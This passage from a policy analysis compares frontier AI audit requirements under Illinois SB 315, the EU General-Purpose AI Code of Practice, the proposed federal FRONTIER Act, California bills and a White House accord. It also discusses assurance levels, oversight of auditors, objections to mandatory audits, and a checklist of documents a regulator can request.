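The auditor's signed report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Under the Act, no audit finding can stop a release. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The Act does, however, forbid large developers from deploying a model in Illinois until they have filed a form listing their owners and contacts and paid a fee.

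### The European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to requiring a safety audit. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote Appendix 3.5, which requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators test the model for serious risks rather than checking the company's paperwork.

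A developer must get an outside evaluation unless it shows that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or it searched early and still couldn't find qualified evaluators. The developer arranges the evaluation and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A bad result from an outside evaluator could give the Commission a reason to act, but it doesn't automatically trigger any of these measures.

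### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require a compliance audit and something close to a safety audit, depending on the developer's size. Developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. The wording largely matches that of the Illinois law, but the auditor would also get access to staff and systems. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), frameworks would have to meet federal minimum requirements, so a company couldn't pass by promising very little.

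Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, both for internal use of models and for public release. The verifier wouldn't necessarily test every model.

Under the bill's standard for adequacy, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors are poorly placed to judge this. A team that can measure how well a model writes attack code has no special ability to estimate its benefits to medicine or the economy, and a generous estimate of those benefits could justify almost any risk. Whoever is responsible for the release should weigh the benefits against the risk, using the auditor's findings about the risk.

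The reporting rules are better because the verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording before officials see it. The verifier must do this at least every six months. If the government and the developer received a report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to say how it will respond. The verifier would then have a week to give a signed opinion on that response, and the developer would have to report to the government by 31 March.

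This procedure involves self-review, because the verifier recommends corrections and then judges whether the developer's response is adequate. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, order extra assessments to check findings or repairs. The Under Secretary should give that work to a different verifier.

A bad report wouldn't stop a launch by itself, and the bill sets no specific penalty for developers who decline the recommended corrections. But if the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and after that for renewable 90-day periods. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day. However, many serious audit failures would fall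 well short of an imminent catastrophic risk.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. It recorded no later action by September. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say the form AI legislation will take is still unclear. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a Democrat, to take over one of the two committees that received the bill.

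The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, which would probably override the one in Illinois. Illinois has prepared for a milder outcome, in which developers could meet its requirement by complying with a federal law that has equivalent audits.

### California and the White House accord

California's existing frontier law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks but doesn't require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the same is true of New York's. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger SB 53's duty to report incidents, because the law defines critical incidents in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident.

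Two other California bills dealt with auditors more directly. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' risk management. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. The legislative session for both bills has ended, and their final text and outcome can be checked in the state's record.

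The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. It sets no terms for the outside audits its signatories pledged, so a demanding safety audit and a brief review of procedures would both satisfy it.

The first table compares the EU Code, the Illinois law and the federal bill.

| | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In use, with the AI Act's enforcement powers behind it | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Bill referred to House committees |
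| Kind of audit | Safety | Compliance | Compliance, plus adequacy for the largest developers |
| Who must be assessed? | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers above two size thresholds |
| Who counts as independent? | Qualified evaluators from outside the developer | Auditors with no financial tie to the developer | The same for compliance auditors; verifiers must show independence from the AI industry |
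| Who chooses and pays? | The developer arranges it | The developer | The developer |
| What must be fixed or disclosed in advance? | Criteria for acceptable risk | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments by launch | The same, plus the verifier's methods |
| Can a finding stop a release? | Only if the developer or Commission acts on it | No | Only if the developer or Commerce Secretary acts on it |

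The second covers the California bills as proposed and the accord.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Session over, outcome to be checked | Session over, outcome to be checked | Signed, voluntary |
| Kind of audit | Certification of risk management | None, as it regulates auditors | Not specified |
| Who must be assessed? | Only developers that apply | Nobody new | Companies that signed |
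| Who counts as independent? | Bodies the state designates | Auditors must enrol with the state | Not specified |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer chooses whether to apply | Left to auditor and client | Not specified |
| What must be fixed or disclosed in advance? | The certifier's plan | The auditor's registration details | Not specified |
| Can a finding stop a release? | No | No | No |

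Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires an auditor to publish its pass marks before testing. Illinois requires the auditor to describe its methods in the report, which it writes after it knows the results.

### Assurance levels and oversight of auditors

Two audits can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

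At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 audits would depend even less on trusting the company, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by it. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

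Suppose a company claims to monitor 99% of its AI agents' actions. An AAL-1 auditor might check how the company calculated the figure. An AAL-2 auditor might recalculate it from the logs and ask engineers what the logs omit. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the company wasn't hiding a group of agents from the logs.

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the model, so auditors could conclude from an AAL-2 audit that a model is dangerous. A company might advertise the level as if it were a safety grade, so auditors should always report the level and the verdict together.

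Someone also has to check that auditors are qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want accreditation to have several tiers and specialities, which makes sense because an expert in cyberattacks may know nothing about pathogens.

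The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, license verifiers. A government licence has more legal force, but a verifier that embarrassed the administration might fear losing it. Expert panels would advise on licensing but couldn't overrule the Under Secretary. A separate body with a secure budget would offer more protection from political pressure.

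Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers good reason to be thorough, but also to list every conceivable fault. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Few evaluators could survive such a lawsuit, so some protection is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues would make legal protection depend on following good practice, which would do more to discourage careless work.

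### Objections to mandatory audits

Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. The Illinois law may even reward vague promises, because a company that promises outside testing "where appropriate" can hardly fail its audit, as it could if it had promised three weeks of testing.

The best reply comes from Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), which says companies will have to show that their processes work as intended instead of only describing them. Illinois also makes developers publish a justification when they materially change a framework, so people would at least notice if a developer weakened one. Neither point helps if the framework was weak from the start. Federal minimum requirements would help in that case, and so would having auditors compare a company's practices with the best in the industry as well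 as with its own policy, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

A shortage of auditors could also lower standards. Illinois accepts firms that hire or contract with people with the right technical expertise, so a large accounting firm might qualify with only a few specialists. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for it. Its adequacy assessments would become compulsory only a year after the government had licensed a verifier with the capacity to take on a client. The delay avoids forcing companies to hire unqualified verifiers, but the duty would never begin if no qualified verifier applied for a licence.

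The number of audits should at least be manageable. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one sponsor says the bill covers only a "handful of companies". Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the Illinois audit duty starts, which would also give auditors practice.

Capture by the industry is harder to prevent. Even some of the people who argue for audits have a stake in them, since several contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo. Their arguments still deserve consideration, but their stake is a reason to have outsiders set the standards. Brundage and colleagues call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

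Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let developers choose their own auditors. This may be their biggest weakness, given what happened in Gujarat when someone other than the audited firms assigned the auditors. Letting the government assign a verifier from the licensed list would be a small but probably valuable change to the federal bill.

Another objection is that a yearly audit is too slow for models that change every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision, which would give a verifier seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, but Illinois has no such rule.

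### Questions for a regulator

A regulator can learn a good deal about an audit's fairness without repeating the tests. The developer should be able to produce each document below, getting it from the auditor if necessary. If a document is missing, the developer should have to explain why, though its absence doesn't prove that the audit was unfair.

| Question | Document |
|---|---|
| Did the auditor set the claims, tests and pass marks before seeing results? | The dated protocol and its log of changes |
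| Did the developer shop for a favourable auditor? | A list of every evaluator it approached or hired, with all their reports |
| Could the verdict affect the auditor's income? | The fee agreement, and a list of credits, investments and other contracts |
| Did the auditor judge its own advice? | A signed list of advice the auditor had given the developer |
| Did the auditor test the system that the developer released? | Records of the checkpoint, system prompt and safeguards at testing and at launch |
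| Could the developer have tuned the model to the tests? | A log of every test item and result it received, and when |
| Could the auditor follow the evidence? | A log of requests for records, systems and interviews, with reasons for each refusal |
| Could staff speak freely? | The written rules on talking to auditors |
| Did the developer have a fair chance to correct mistakes? | Its comments on the draft, with the auditor's replies |
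| Did pressure change the verdict? | The auditor's dated first verdict, alongside the published one |
| Did the model pass only after repeated attempts? | A list of every test and retest, including failures |
| Would the audit have caught a serious fault? | Results from trials of the same method on models with planted faults |
| Did the people who approved the release see the finding in time? | The dated release decision, with the auditor's verdict attached |
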